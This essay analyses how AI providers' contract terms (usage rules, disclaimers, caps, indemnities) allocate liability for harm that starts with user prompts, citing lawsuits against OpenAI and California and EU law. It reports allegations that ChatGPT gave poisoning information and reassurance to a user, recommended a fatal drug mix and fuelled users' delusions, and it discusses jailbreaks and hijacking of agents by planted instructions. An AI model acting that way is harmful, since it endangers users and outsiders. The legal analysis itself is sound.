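# How contractual carve-outs for user prompts shape incentives to harden AI models against misuse

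## Prompts, safeguards and the people who can be harmed

Contracts for AI models usually cover what happens when someone uses a model to do harm. Many include a prompt carve-out, a term that applies when the harm began with what a user typed or with a breach of the usage rules. It either exempts the provider (the company that runs the model) from liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, or withdraws a protection the provider had offered. Such terms raise an old worry in law and economics, that a company that does not pay for accidents has less reason to prevent them. The worry has some force with AI models because the provider can make misuse harder, which is called hardening, in ways that hardly anyone else can.

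In November 2026 James Gates, a man from North Carolina, sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*, she had routinely used ChatGPT for work and household questions before she asked it about the marriage, which was heading for divorce. Gates says she then asked about a poison. She allegedly framed the questions as self-protection, in case her husband slipped it to her. The chatbot gave her the information, and one of its replies included the words "you're asking it for exactly the right reason". Gates had already been violently ill, from an unidentified cause, when he found a handwritten list of substances and doses with a reminder at the top to clear the conversations.

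All this is his account. Prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder in 2025 and dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. Press reports differ on whether a grand jury has charged her since. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police.

If Gates can prove what he alleges, his wife would certainly be liable, because she would have harmed him on purpose. But few individuals could pay what a court might award for a serious poisoning, and lawyers call a defendant who is too poor to pay "judgment-proof". OpenAI has far more money. Whether it owes him any depends on what it could have done about those prompts and on what legal connection, if any, it has to a man who took no part in the conversations.

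### Between the prompt and the output

A prompt is whatever the user gives the model, such as a question, an instruction or a document to work on. The output may be text, an image, computer code or, increasingly, an action such as running a program. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. Taken literally, this means every chatbot output starts from an input, so a carve-out for all harm that begins with user input would exclude nearly all the harm a chatbot could cause, though how much a real clause excludes depends on its wording.

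The model also cannot verify a user's stated reason for asking. The same prompt could come from a woman who fears her husband will poison her or from one who plans to poison him.

Providers can act at several points, starting with training. A model first learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The provider then trains it further on examples of how to respond, some of which teach it to refuse dangerous requests. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, which can fail when a request looks unlike the examples. Providers therefore also use filters, which are separate programs that check prompts or outputs and block what looks dangerous.

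AI companies have to decide which subjects their filters cover. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that the company already had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they are right, the lack of a block for those conversations reflected the company's priorities.

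With output monitoring, the provider uses software or human reviewers to check conversations, during or after use, for signs of misuse that a single exchange might not reveal. Students, gardeners and crime novelists all ask about toxic substances, so one such question means little, but a long series of them about one particular person means more. A provider that spots such a pattern can warn the user, suspend or ban the account, or tell the police. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, and PBS reports that she argues ChatGPT should have had guardrails to let someone know that police might need to investigate. A ban stops further use of the account but can't take back what the user has already read.

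(Filters, monitoring and bans all assume that the model runs on computers the provider controls. If the provider publishes the model for anyone to download, it keeps only what it managed to train in, and other people can train that out again.)

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its safeguards should refuse. Some jailbreaks take skill and many attempts, while others are little more than a false story. Whether the Gates case involves one is open to argument. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarises the suit as claiming that ChatGPT fuelled the wife's delusions that her husband was abusive before it gave her a "personalized plan" to kill him. On that account, she may have half believed her own explanation, and the chatbot had helped her to believe it. A carve-out for misuse is simple to apply when a stranger tricks a sound model, but much harder when the injured person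 says that the model helped lead the user to misuse it.

Besides taking engineering work, hardening a model can turn away legitimate customers. A filter strict enough to have stopped Gates's wife would also block customers who ask the same questions out of real fear.

### Who gets hurt, and who agreed to what

The user types the prompt and accepted the provider's terms when opening an account. The user can also be the person harmed. In May 2026 the family of a college student, Samuel Nelson, sued OpenAI over his fatal overdose. The family alleges that the chatbot actively recommended the mixture of substances he took, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Nelson had a contract with OpenAI, but his parents, who are bringing the suit, may never have read it.

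A business customer is a firm that builds the model into its own product, such as a travel company with a chatbot on its website, or gives it to its staff, such as a bank whose employees use it to draft letters. It also has a contract with the provider, usually a longer one, which a large firm's lawyers may have negotiated. The people typing are often the firm's own customers, whom it cannot choose or supervise.

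A third party is someone harmed by a model's output who never agreed to any terms. James Gates presents himself as one. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, is suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reports the estate's claim that the chatbot intensified the son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. The Florida State widow is also a third party, because the person allegedly using ChatGPT was the man accused of the shooting, who has pleaded not guilty.

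Third parties are often involved in this litigation. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company faced more than 50 such suits, including 30 new ones over ChatGPT's alleged role in the school massacre at Tumbler Ridge. Presumably, few of the people hurt there took part in the conversations at issue. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm, since one event can produce dozens, but it suggests that much of OpenAI's legal exposure involves people who were never bound by its terms of service.

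### Contract and tort

Contract law enforces promises between the people who made them. If a provider promises a business customer that its service will be available 99 percent of the time and fails to deliver, the customer can sue for breach of contract. Someone outside the agreement generally cannot sue under it, and for the same reason the agreement generally cannot take away that person's rights.

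Tort law covers wrongs that do not depend on any promise. For example, a driver owes care to pedestrians he has never met. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) applies the same idea to AI companies. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and a company owes that duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. A contract can limit the duty in certain cases, but it does not create it. So OpenAI's terms may weaken a claim by a user who accepted them, while a third party's claim is based on the general duty and does not depend on the terms.

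American tort law has several standards for deciding when a company must pay:

- Under negligence, the company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the injury. Its safeguards are then central evidence.
- Under strict liability, it pays even if it took all due care. Courts apply this to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and they seldom lengthen the list.
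- Product liability is a special body of rules for defective products. Although people often call it strict, van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture, with some rules close to negligence and others stricter, and with large differences from state to state.

Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only one of these theories that clearly applies to AI developers today. Product liability may also apply, but only if courts decide that a model is a product and not a service, and no state court has clearly settled that question for software in general. Daily Pioneer notes that AI companies in pending cases argue that chatbot output is protected speech outside product liability law. Because of this uncertainty, plaintiffs' lawyers plead several theories together, as the Raine family's did with claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

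Negligence law can cover misuse of an AI system. In one hypothetical case, a company releases a powerful system without examining how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal then uses the system to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who devised the case, think it plausible that the company would be liable, but they assume that the criminal could not have written the worm without the system and that reasonable safeguards would have stopped him. A real plaintiff has to prove such facts. Gates would need to show that the chatbot's answers affected what happened to him, which is difficult if a library book would have been just as useful. Many other victims will never get to court because they won't know that an AI system was involved.

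Negligence law also has a gap that affects the three kinds of victim unequally. It covers physical injury and property damage well, but it imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions through its developer's carelessness and defrauds a consumer, who recovers nothing from the developer under existing negligence doctrine. Business customers mostly suffer financial losses, so tort law offers them little and they depend on their contracts. A carve-out can therefore decide whether they recover their losses, while it may hardly matter to someone in Gates's position.

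### How the terms move the cost

Apart from the prompt carve-out, three kinds of contract term allocate most of the risk. In a disclaimer, the provider says that it makes no promise about quality or safety, or that it accepts no liability for some kind of harm. A liability cap limits what the provider pays to a fixed sum or to the fees it has received. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover the other's losses when outsiders bring claims.

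The travel company from the earlier example might pay $60,000 a year for its chatbot. A visitor manipulates the chatbot into producing something that injures an outsider, who sues the company for $2 million. The company tries to recover the money from the provider. If the contract has a disclaimer, the company can't claim that the provider broke a promise about safety. If some claim survives the disclaimer, a cap set at one year's fees limits it to $60,000. An indemnity from the provider could cover the whole $2 million. But if the indemnity has a carve-out for prompts that break the usage rules, the visitor's behaviour cancels it, and the company must pay for something it didn't do and couldn't easily have prevented.

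A customer can also agree to indemnify the provider. If the travel company has done so and the outsider sues the provider directly and wins, the provider can recover the money from the travel company. The outsider still gets paid, but the provider ends up paying none of it. The same promise from an ordinary user is worth only as much as the user owns, which may be very little.

### The question

Critics of prompt carve-outs point out that only the provider can retrain the model or tighten its filters, and that doing so takes engineers' time and annoys customers whose requests are refused. If the provider's contracts shift the losses from misuse to others, it bears these burdens while others get the benefit. Critics argue that holding the user responsible doesn't fix this, because someone who lies to a chatbot in order to poison a person won't be deterred by the terms of service. The strong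 form of their claim is that carve-outs remove the provider's reason to harden its models. Gates's suit makes a related allegation, that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety.

The rival view is that a carve-out rightly puts the cost of misuse on the user who chose to do harm, because she knew what she wanted the information for and the provider did not. The law similarly blames a poisoner before it blames the shop that sold her the weedkiller. OpenAI took this line when Florida opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's part in the university shooting, saying that the bot was "not responsible" (Ars Technica, *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting*, 2026). Another argument for this view is that a provider that had to pay for every misuse might withdraw useful abilities from everyone, including people who would use them to protect themselves. Ramakrishnan raises a version of this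 concern about liability stricter than negligence.

The two camps disagree about facts as well as blame. They disagree about how much of the cost of misuse the contracts shift away from providers, given that third parties never signed them. They also disagree about whether providers harden their models because they expect to pay for misuse, or for other reasons that would apply whatever the contracts said.

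## What the contracts say about harm that starts with a prompt

Providers usually build a prompt carve-out from several standard clauses: usage rules, a statement that the user is responsible for inputs and outputs, a disclaimer, a liability cap and often an indemnity from the user. They combine these clauses differently for individuals and businesses.

OpenAI, the defendant in the Gates suit, has separate contracts for individuals and businesses. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, 2026, cover individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where a separate version applies. A Services Agreement covers businesses that give ChatGPT to their staff or build OpenAI's models into their own products through its developer interface (API). The current agreement also dates from January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in such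 documents. ConductAtlas's extracts and summary match the May 2025 version on the exclusion of indirect losses, the liability cap and the indemnity for intellectual property.

The best count for the wider market comes from two American law professors. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) analyses the terms of 86 tools, downloaded between January and May 2025.

| Clause | Tools (of 86) | Share |
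|---|---|---|
| Provider excludes or limits promises about quality | 84 | 97.7% |
| Provider excludes whole categories of damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| User must indemnify the provider | 75 | 87.2% |
| Provider purports to void negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Provider fixes or caps damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Disputes go to arbitration | 47 | 54.7% |
| Provider indemnifies the user for infringing output | 2 | 2.3% |

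These figures describe standard public terms. Newman and Sawicki left out the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and products such as IBM Watson, whose customers rely heavily on private documents. They also counted each tool once, so ChatGPT has the same weight as a small image editor.

### Rules about use

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, ban many uses, including violence, weapons development, fraud and "illicit activities, goods, or services". They also ban "circumventing our safeguards", which covers jailbreaks directly. Under the Terms of Use, individuals may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The May 2025 Services Agreement has the same wording for business customers, who also promise not to let their own users bypass them. A jailbreak therefore breaks the contract even if the answer is harmless.

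Other providers have similar rules. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of six consumer chatbots (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT) from an EU customer's standpoint, using the versions of November 6, 2025. All except Gemini's explicitly banned jailbreaking. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective October 8, 2025) include its Acceptable Use Policy, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the contract.

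The usual penalty for breaking these rules is losing the account, but the rules matter more to the provider once someone has been harmed, because a breach supports the misuse defence, the argument that the user's improper use, and not the product, caused the harm. A breach can also trigger other clauses, such as a duty to reimburse the provider.

OpenAI's Terms of Use let it suspend an account whose use "could cause risk or harm" to its users or anyone else, but do not require it to. A user who is harmed after OpenAI overlooked a dangerous pattern in the account therefore cannot sue over the failure to suspend it as a breach of those terms.

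OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing", so an outsider who jailbreaks the model to report the weakness breaks the rules, as does someone who jailbreaks it to commit a crime. OpenAI can approve exceptions for particular partners, so some outside testing can continue. But uninvited testers risk losing their accounts, and their reports are one way a provider can learn what needs hardening.

### Responsibility for inputs and outputs

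Under OpenAI's consumer terms, "You are responsible for Content", which means both input and output. The May 2025 Services Agreement makes the business customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". It also states that OpenAI "will not be responsible or liable for any Customer Content", which again covers both input and output. This disclaimer is about as close as OpenAI's contracts come to a blanket prompt carve-out, one that applies regardless of what the customer or the provider did to prevent the harm.

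Holding users responsible for prompts they wrote is easier to justify than holding them responsible for the output of a model they cannot inspect. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services made users liable for both, particularly for third-party complaints, and that no provider accepted liability for either. They object that a provider combines the user's words with its own hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before the model responds. All six services also use automated filtering without describing how it works. A user who gets a bad output can only change the prompt and hope for a better one.

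Pandit and colleagues cite a recent case involving the chatbot Grok. After people used it to produce child sexual abuse material, X repeated that only users were responsible for outputs. Someone who deliberately asks for such material is plainly to blame, but the clauses apply equally to someone who asked for something innocent.

Earlier contracts allocated risk in the same way. Edwards and colleagues (2024) examined the terms of 13 providers and found, as Pandit and colleagues summarise it, that users unconditionally bore the risk of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content. Edwards and colleagues called the trend "platformisation" because providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like websites that host other people's posts. The comparison is strained, since a website doesn't write the posts it hosts. Edwards and colleagues also considered whether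 competition would lead to fairer terms, but thought it more likely that a few powerful companies would keep imposing the clauses that suited them best.

Still, "responsible" is a vaguer word than "liable". OpenAI can cite its consumer clause in its defense when a user sues over an output, but the clause does not in itself oblige the user to pay OpenAI or anyone else.

The same approach now covers actions as well as text. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, 2026, cover "dots and related agentic features", which can make purchases and send messages for the user. The user is "responsible for actions they take" on his behalf, and must set limits and review those actions in proportion to the possible consequences. Such an agent reads web pages and messages written by strangers, which could contain instructions meant to hijack it. The harm would then start with an input the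 user never typed or saw. The wording makes no exception for this, although a user could argue that a hijacked agent was no longer acting on his behalf.

### "As is" and "at your own risk"

OpenAI provides its consumer services "as is", the usual legal wording for disclaiming warranties (promises about quality). The terms for nearly every tool in Newman and Sawicki's sample include a similar disclaimer.

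That formula leaves negligence claims open. Providers try to address these through assumption of risk, the idea that someone who knowingly accepts a danger cannot complain if it causes harm. OpenAI's users accept that any use of outputs "is at your sole risk". In the terms that Newman and Sawicki collected, users of Anthropic's Claude accepted that their use was "solely at your own risk".

Newman and Sawicki count such lines among the terms that purport to void negligence claims, so their figure of 84.9 percent combines mild and sweeping wording, which courts may treat differently. The line they quote from Claude's terms does not mention negligence. In the much blunter terms for Adobe's image generator Firefly, Adobe and its partners "specifically disclaim all liability for any actions" that result from the customer's use. The two professors think terms like Adobe's go further than any found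 in earlier studies of online contracts, and they call the enforceability of such terms unclear.

Business customers get slightly more protection. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation "when used in accordance with this Agreement". This condition works as a prompt carve-out. If a visitor jailbreaks the travel company's chatbot, OpenAI can argue that the warranty did not apply because the visitor's use broke the agreement.

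Even this limited promise does not cover beta services, which are features that OpenAI releases for testing. OpenAI gives no warranties for them and excludes them from its indemnities, and under the May 2025 agreement it accepts no liability for them. It therefore carries the least contractual risk for features that, according to the same agreement, have not gone through the same security measures and auditing as the rest.

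### Limits on what the provider pays

Even if a user's claim gets past the disclaimers, OpenAI's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, and someone on a free plan $100. The terms also exclude "indirect" and "consequential" damages, which cover knock-on losses such as lost profits.

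These amounts are typical. Newman and Sawicki found that, of the 72 tools with such a clause, 41 combined a fixed sum with the fees paid, 24 used only the fees and seven used only a fixed sum. The fixed sums ranged from $50 to $500. A cap based only on fees is zero for a free tool, and the two professors suggest that drafters may have added a fixed sum because they feared a court would reject a cap of zero.

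The cap would be the same for a wrong train time as for a fatal overdose, however careless the provider was, unless the law of the user's state or country requires otherwise. OpenAI's terms allow for this by applying the limits only as far as the law permits.

OpenAI's business customers have better terms on paper than its consumers. The May 2025 business agreement caps each side's liability at the fees from the previous 12 months, but the cap does not apply to gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct. A business that could prove OpenAI had recklessly neglected its safeguards might therefore recover its whole loss. The consumer terms have no such exception, so individual users must rely on local law.

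Neither OpenAI nor a business customer normally owes the other for indirect losses, but the customer loses that protection if it breaks the usage restrictions, which include letting its own users bypass safeguards. A successful jailbreak by one of those users could increase what the customer owes OpenAI, although the cap on the total would often still apply. OpenAI loses the same protection if it breaches its promised security measures. The contract lists no separate exception for a model that fails to refuse.

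Individuals who use ChatGPT also agree to take most disputes to arbitration, where an arbitrator hears the case in private instead of a judge and jury, and to bring claims individually rather than as a class. Few lawyers would want to arbitrate a single claim worth $240. Users can opt out of these terms within 30 days of opening an account.

### When the user must reimburse the provider

An indemnity from the user can do more for the provider than a disclaimer or a cap, because it covers claims by outsiders.

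Of the 75 tools whose users must indemnify the provider, 85.3 percent apply the duty when the user breaches the terms. Eighty percent apply it to claims arising from use of the service in general, 74.7 percent to claims arising from the user's content, and 13.3 percent to claims arising from AI output. The figures overlap because most contracts have several of these triggers. Even when a contract doesn't name output, users may have to cover claims about it, since a claim about an output will usually also be a claim about use of the service.

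An indemnity triggered by "use" applies even when the user has not misused the tool. An ordinary request may produce an image that closely resembles a protected one, and the user then has to cover the provider's legal costs. Newman and Sawicki call users "copyright crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. In 36 of the tools, the user also promises that using the service will infringe nobody's rights, so even an accidental infringement is a breach that triggers the indemnity. Newman and Sawicki accept that it may be unfair to make a provider pay when a user deliberately evades its guardrails, but they object to clauses that reach far beyond that case.

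OpenAI's current consumer terms are narrower than most in the sample because they require users to indemnify the company only "if you are a business or organization". If Gates won damages from OpenAI, the company could not seek indemnity from his wife under these terms, assuming she held her account as an individual. OpenAI gives up little, because most individuals could not pay a large award anyway, and demanding repayment from a grieving family would look terrible.

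Businesses can afford to pay claims, and OpenAI's contract with them is much tougher. Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer indemnifies OpenAI against third-party claims related to any use that breaks the agreement, to the customer's own applications, or to Customer Content. A claim about something the travel company's chatbot wrote would fall under at least one of these categories even if the company had done nothing wrong. Because the liability cap does not apply to indemnities, a company that pays OpenAI $60,000 a year could owe it millions.

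When a third party wins a claim against OpenAI for harm, OpenAI bears the cost if the user was an individual, but can pass it on to a business if the user reached the model through that business's account.

### Copyright indemnities and the filter condition

OpenAI now also promises customers of its API and of ChatGPT Enterprise that it will cover third-party claims that an output infringes intellectual property. Business customers had worried that a model might reproduce protected work and leave them to face the lawsuit. Under the May 2025 agreement, this promise is exempt from any cap, and OpenAI can't materially weaken it without the customer's written consent. Ordinary users seldom get similar protection. In Newman and Sawicki's sample, only Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot offered it.

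The promise has six exclusions in the November 2026 Service terms. OpenAI does not have to pay where:

- the customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to infringe;
- they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features;
- someone modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere;
- they had no right to use the input or the files with which they customised the model;
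- the claim concerns a trademark and arises from use of the output in trade;
- the output came from a third party's offering.

The exclusion for what the customer should have known is an ordinary prompt carve-out, because someone who asks for a famous cartoon character by name should expect to get one.

The exclusion for disabled filters has a more useful effect, because the customer can avoid it by leaving the filters on. Its protection then stays uncapped, provided no other exclusion applies. A company that switches a filter off to get faster or less restricted answers risks losing that protection. The condition also covers the company's own users, so the company has a reason to lock the filter settings.

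OpenAI also has a financial reason to improve its filters, because it pays when an infringing output gets through even though the customer left every filter on. The contracts don't show whether providers have built stronger copyright filters for this reason.

Under this wording, a user who clicks past a warning has probably "ignored" a safety feature. It is less clear whether a user who gets past an active filter by phrasing a request cleverly has done so, although that user would often have known that the output was likely to infringe.

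The blanket exclusion of liability for Customer Content, by contrast, applies in the same way whether the travel company ran every available filter or none. The company still has a general reason to be careful, since it bears the loss, but no particular precaution entitles it to protection from OpenAI. The clause also gives OpenAI no reason to improve anything, because OpenAI owes the customer nothing under it, however weak the filters were.

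OpenAI uses both approaches in the same document. Its Prompt-to-Voice feature creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers must get consent before reproducing a real person's voice, tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated, and leave OpenAI's markers of AI origin in place. A customer that does all this still gets no indemnity, because OpenAI excludes the feature completely. The rules may still deter abuse, but following them does not preserve indemnity the way leaving copyright filters on can.

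The filter condition could work for other kinds of harm. A provider could promise to cover claims for physical injury as long as the customer kept the safety filters on. OpenAI's standard business contract contains no such promise, so customers have no injury coverage to lose by turning the filters off.

### The same output with three victims

Suppose a chatbot has safeguards against explaining how to disable the safety cut-off on a gas heater. Someone claims to be a licensed technician, and the chatbot gives him the instructions. A fire follows and causes a $300,000 loss. What the victim could claim from OpenAI under the contract text depends on who the victim is, leaving aside whether a court would enforce that text.

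**A user on a consumer plan.** The man who typed the prompt pays $20 a month, and the fire injures him. Under the Terms of Use, he was responsible for the input and output and used the output at his sole risk. If the false story counts as bypassing a safety measure, he also broke the usage rules. If any claim survives, the cap limits it to $240, and he would probably have to pursue it in arbitration. He therefore bears at least $299,760 of the loss himself.

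**A business customer.** This time the man gets the same instructions from a chatbot on the website of a hardware retailer, which pays OpenAI $60,000 a year. The fire injures a neighbour, who sues the retailer and wins $300,000. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't cover the retailer's loss because it applies only to intellectual property. The retailer could try to claim under the warranty, but it would have to show that the service failed to match its documentation while in proper use. Even then, it could recover at most $60,000 unless OpenAI was grossly negligent. If the neighbour sues OpenAI instead and wins, the retailer has to reimburse the full $300,000.

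Suppose instead that the chatbot had produced a copy of a protected drawing and the artist had won $300,000. OpenAI would pay all of it, as long as the retailer had kept the filters on and no other exclusion applied.

A neighbour who has not accepted OpenAI's terms is not bound by the $240 cap, the "sole risk" clause or the agreement to arbitrate. She can sue OpenAI for negligence for the whole $300,000, but she would have to prove that reasonable safeguards would have prevented the fire.

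If she wins, how much OpenAI ultimately pays depends on which chatbot the man used, a choice she had no part in. If he used his own ChatGPT account, OpenAI pays the $300,000 and has no indemnity to recover it. If he used the retailer's chatbot, OpenAI can recover the full amount from the retailer and bears the loss only if the retailer can't pay.

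## When courts let a provider rely on the user's misuse

A provider sued over misuse has two defences, which its lawyers often plead together. The contract defence is that the claimant agreed to bear the risk or to a cap on what he could recover. The misuse defence is that the user's conduct is to blame rather than the product. It belongs to tort law and needs no contract, so OpenAI can raise it even against someone like Gates, who accepted no terms.

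The contract defence works only if a contract existed, it binds the person suing, and the law lets people give up that kind of claim.

### Whom the terms bind

American courts generally ask whether a website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and whether the user took some action showing agreement. AI companies sometimes fail this test. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a California federal judge found that neither the sign-up screen nor the chat screen for Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave adequate notice. xAI was only trying to move the case to Texas under a venue clause, but a user could make the same argument against a disclaimer in the same document. A company can fix the problem by redesigning a screen, so this argument mainly helps people who signed up before the redesign.

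Minors have a stronger argument. California's Family Code lets them cancel most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If a minor dies within that period, his heirs can cancel for him. Some courts have refused to let minors keep using a website while rejecting its terms, but that objection is much weaker when the minor has died and can no longer use the site.

The terms an adult user accepted can limit some claims by the user's relatives. In the ChatGPT death cases, many parents and spouses sue both for themselves and as the dead person's "successor-in-interest". As successors, they bring the claim the user would have had, along with any terms the user accepted. For themselves, they sue over their own loss, and California courts usually don't hold them to an arbitration clause they never agreed to, except in medical malpractice cases. But the user's agreement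 can still defeat their own claim, as in *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), where a 19-year-old had signed a release before the scuba course on which he died. The court held that his acceptance of the risk defeated his parents' claim too.

The terms do not bind public authorities or outsiders such as Gates. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court let a federal agency sue on behalf of a worker who had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency had not agreed to do so. By contrast, judges expect companies to read what they sign, and usually enforce disclaimers and liability caps between businesses.

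### What a user can give up in California

California law governs OpenAI's consumer terms. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids any contract meant to exempt someone from responsibility for his own fraud, wilful injury to others or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the Supreme Court of California held that even a clause that only limits damages cannot protect a company that wilfully injures the other party. So neither a $240 cap nor a cap of one year's fees would protect OpenAI if a customer proved that it had harmed them on purpose, though few plaintiffs will be able to prove that.

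Gross negligence is a more realistic claim. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed a release. The court held that the release could not cover gross negligence, which it defined as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. California law supplies this exception even though OpenAI's consumer terms leave it out. But a provider with a large safety team and several layers of filters has clearly taken some care, even if the filters work badly. The exception therefore helps users mainly when a provider has done almost nothing, and does little for those who complain that the safeguards should have been better.

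For ordinary carelessness, the leading case is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). A hospital had made a patient sign a release as a condition of admission, and the court refused to enforce it because it affected the public interest. The judges listed six signs of such a contract, not all of which have to be present:

- the business is of a kind thought suitable for public regulation;
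- it performs a service of great importance, often a practical necessity for some people;
- it serves any member of the public who meets its standards;
- it has a decisive advantage in bargaining;
- it uses a standard contract that offers no option to pay more for protection against negligence;
- the customer's person or property comes under its control.

ChatGPT clearly has some of these features. OpenAI offers it to almost anyone on standard terms, and consumers cannot pay more for better legal protection. Lawmakers increasingly treat chatbots as suitable for regulation. It is less clear that a chatbot is a practical necessity, since users can switch to a rival or do without. Users are also not under the company's control the way hospital patients are, though plaintiffs who describe psychological dependence on a chatbot may argue otherwise. California courts have often enforced releases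 signed at gyms and ski slopes. A judge could rule either way on a general-purpose chatbot, and might well treat medical advice differently from help with a holiday.

OpenAI's wording is also a problem for it because California courts require a release to be clear and resolve ambiguities against the company that wrote it. Its terms have users accept outputs at their "sole risk", in a paragraph that mostly warns about factual errors. A user who agrees to this has arguably accepted the risk of a wrong answer, but it is a stretch to say he has also accepted the risk that the chatbot will encourage him to hurt himself.

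This analysis is unnecessary if strict product liability applies. Since the 1960s, California courts have treated that liability as a rule of tort law that a seller cannot disclaim when a defective product injures a consumer. OpenAI therefore has reason to argue that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, both to avoid this stricter standard and to be able to try to use its disclaimers against injury claims.

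Courts have split on similar arguments. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. A Florida federal judge treated the chatbot as a product for her claims because they concerned specific design features. In 2023, a California trial judge had found that Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the social media addiction litigation examined the platforms' functions one at a time. A feature-by-feature approach would help plaintiffs who object to a missing filter, because they could argue that the safeguard is itself a design choice.

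### Consumers in the EU

EU law is much stricter about these clauses. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. An annex lists examples of terms that may be unfair, starting with those that exclude or limit a business's liability when its act or omission kills or injures a consumer. German law voids such exclusions in standard terms, and EU product liability rules that apply from December 9, 2026 separately ban waivers.

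The consequences of overreaching also differ. Drafters of American contracts often apply a limit "to the extent the law permits", hoping a judge will trim the clause and enforce the rest. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that national judges may not rewrite an unfair consumer term to make it fair, so a provider that asks for too much can lose the whole clause.

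The directive still leaves room for a narrow carve-out. A term that holds customers responsible for crimes they deliberately commit with a chatbot would be much easier to defend than one that holds them responsible for everything the model writes. The directive does not protect business customers, but some countries, including Germany, extend part of the protection to them.

### Misuse as a defence in tort

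Product liability law defines "misuse" more narrowly than ordinary speech, where the word covers any use the maker did not want. California's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove that someone misused the product in a way "so highly extraordinary" that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should count as the sole cause of the harm. Furniture makers know that people stand on chairs, so if a chair collapses under someone changing a light bulb, its maker cannot escape liability by pointing to a label that says the chair is for sitting.

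Jailbreaks are similar, because providers know a great deal about them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, wrote that there were "too many such works to count" showing how people could get past safety guardrails, and noted that OpenAI itself had identified foreign groups using its systems for disinformation. Every such publication makes it harder for a provider to call the next jailbreak unforeseeable. So does a usage policy that bans circumventing safeguards, because the ban suggests that the provider anticipated such attempts. The plaintiff has to show that the provider foresaw the general kind of misuse, not the exact prompt.

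Knowing about a danger can also increase the damages a seller owes. According to slides on chatbot liability from George Mason University (2026), courts have awarded punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, against sellers that knew of a danger and failed to warn of it, or that failed to study a known risk adequately.

A plaintiff who proves that misuse was foreseeable must still show that the provider could reasonably have prevented it. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email, which tricks people into giving up passwords and may look exactly like an innocent message. A provider can foresee that criminals will ask for such emails and still have no good way to refuse those requests. A difficult jailbreak helps the provider, because safeguards that took a determined expert hundreds of attempts to bypass were probably reasonable. It is easy to criticise a safeguard that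 users can bypass with a one-line story.

The user's fault can also reduce what the provider pays without eliminating it. Under comparative fault, a jury divides responsibility by percentage, and California applies this to strict product liability as well as negligence. Suppose a third party suffers $500,000 in medical costs and lost earnings and $1.5 million in pain and suffering, and the jury puts 80 percent of the fault on the user and 20 percent on the provider. In California, each defendant is liable for all the economic loss but only for its own share of the pain and suffering. If the user has no money, the provider pays the full $500,000 plus $300,000 for pain and suffering, which is 40 percent of the total harm.

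If the person who misused the model is also the one injured, the same 80 percent share of fault is deducted from his whole claim, leaving him $400,000. An innocent outsider's claim is worth more, even before a court considers the terms of service.

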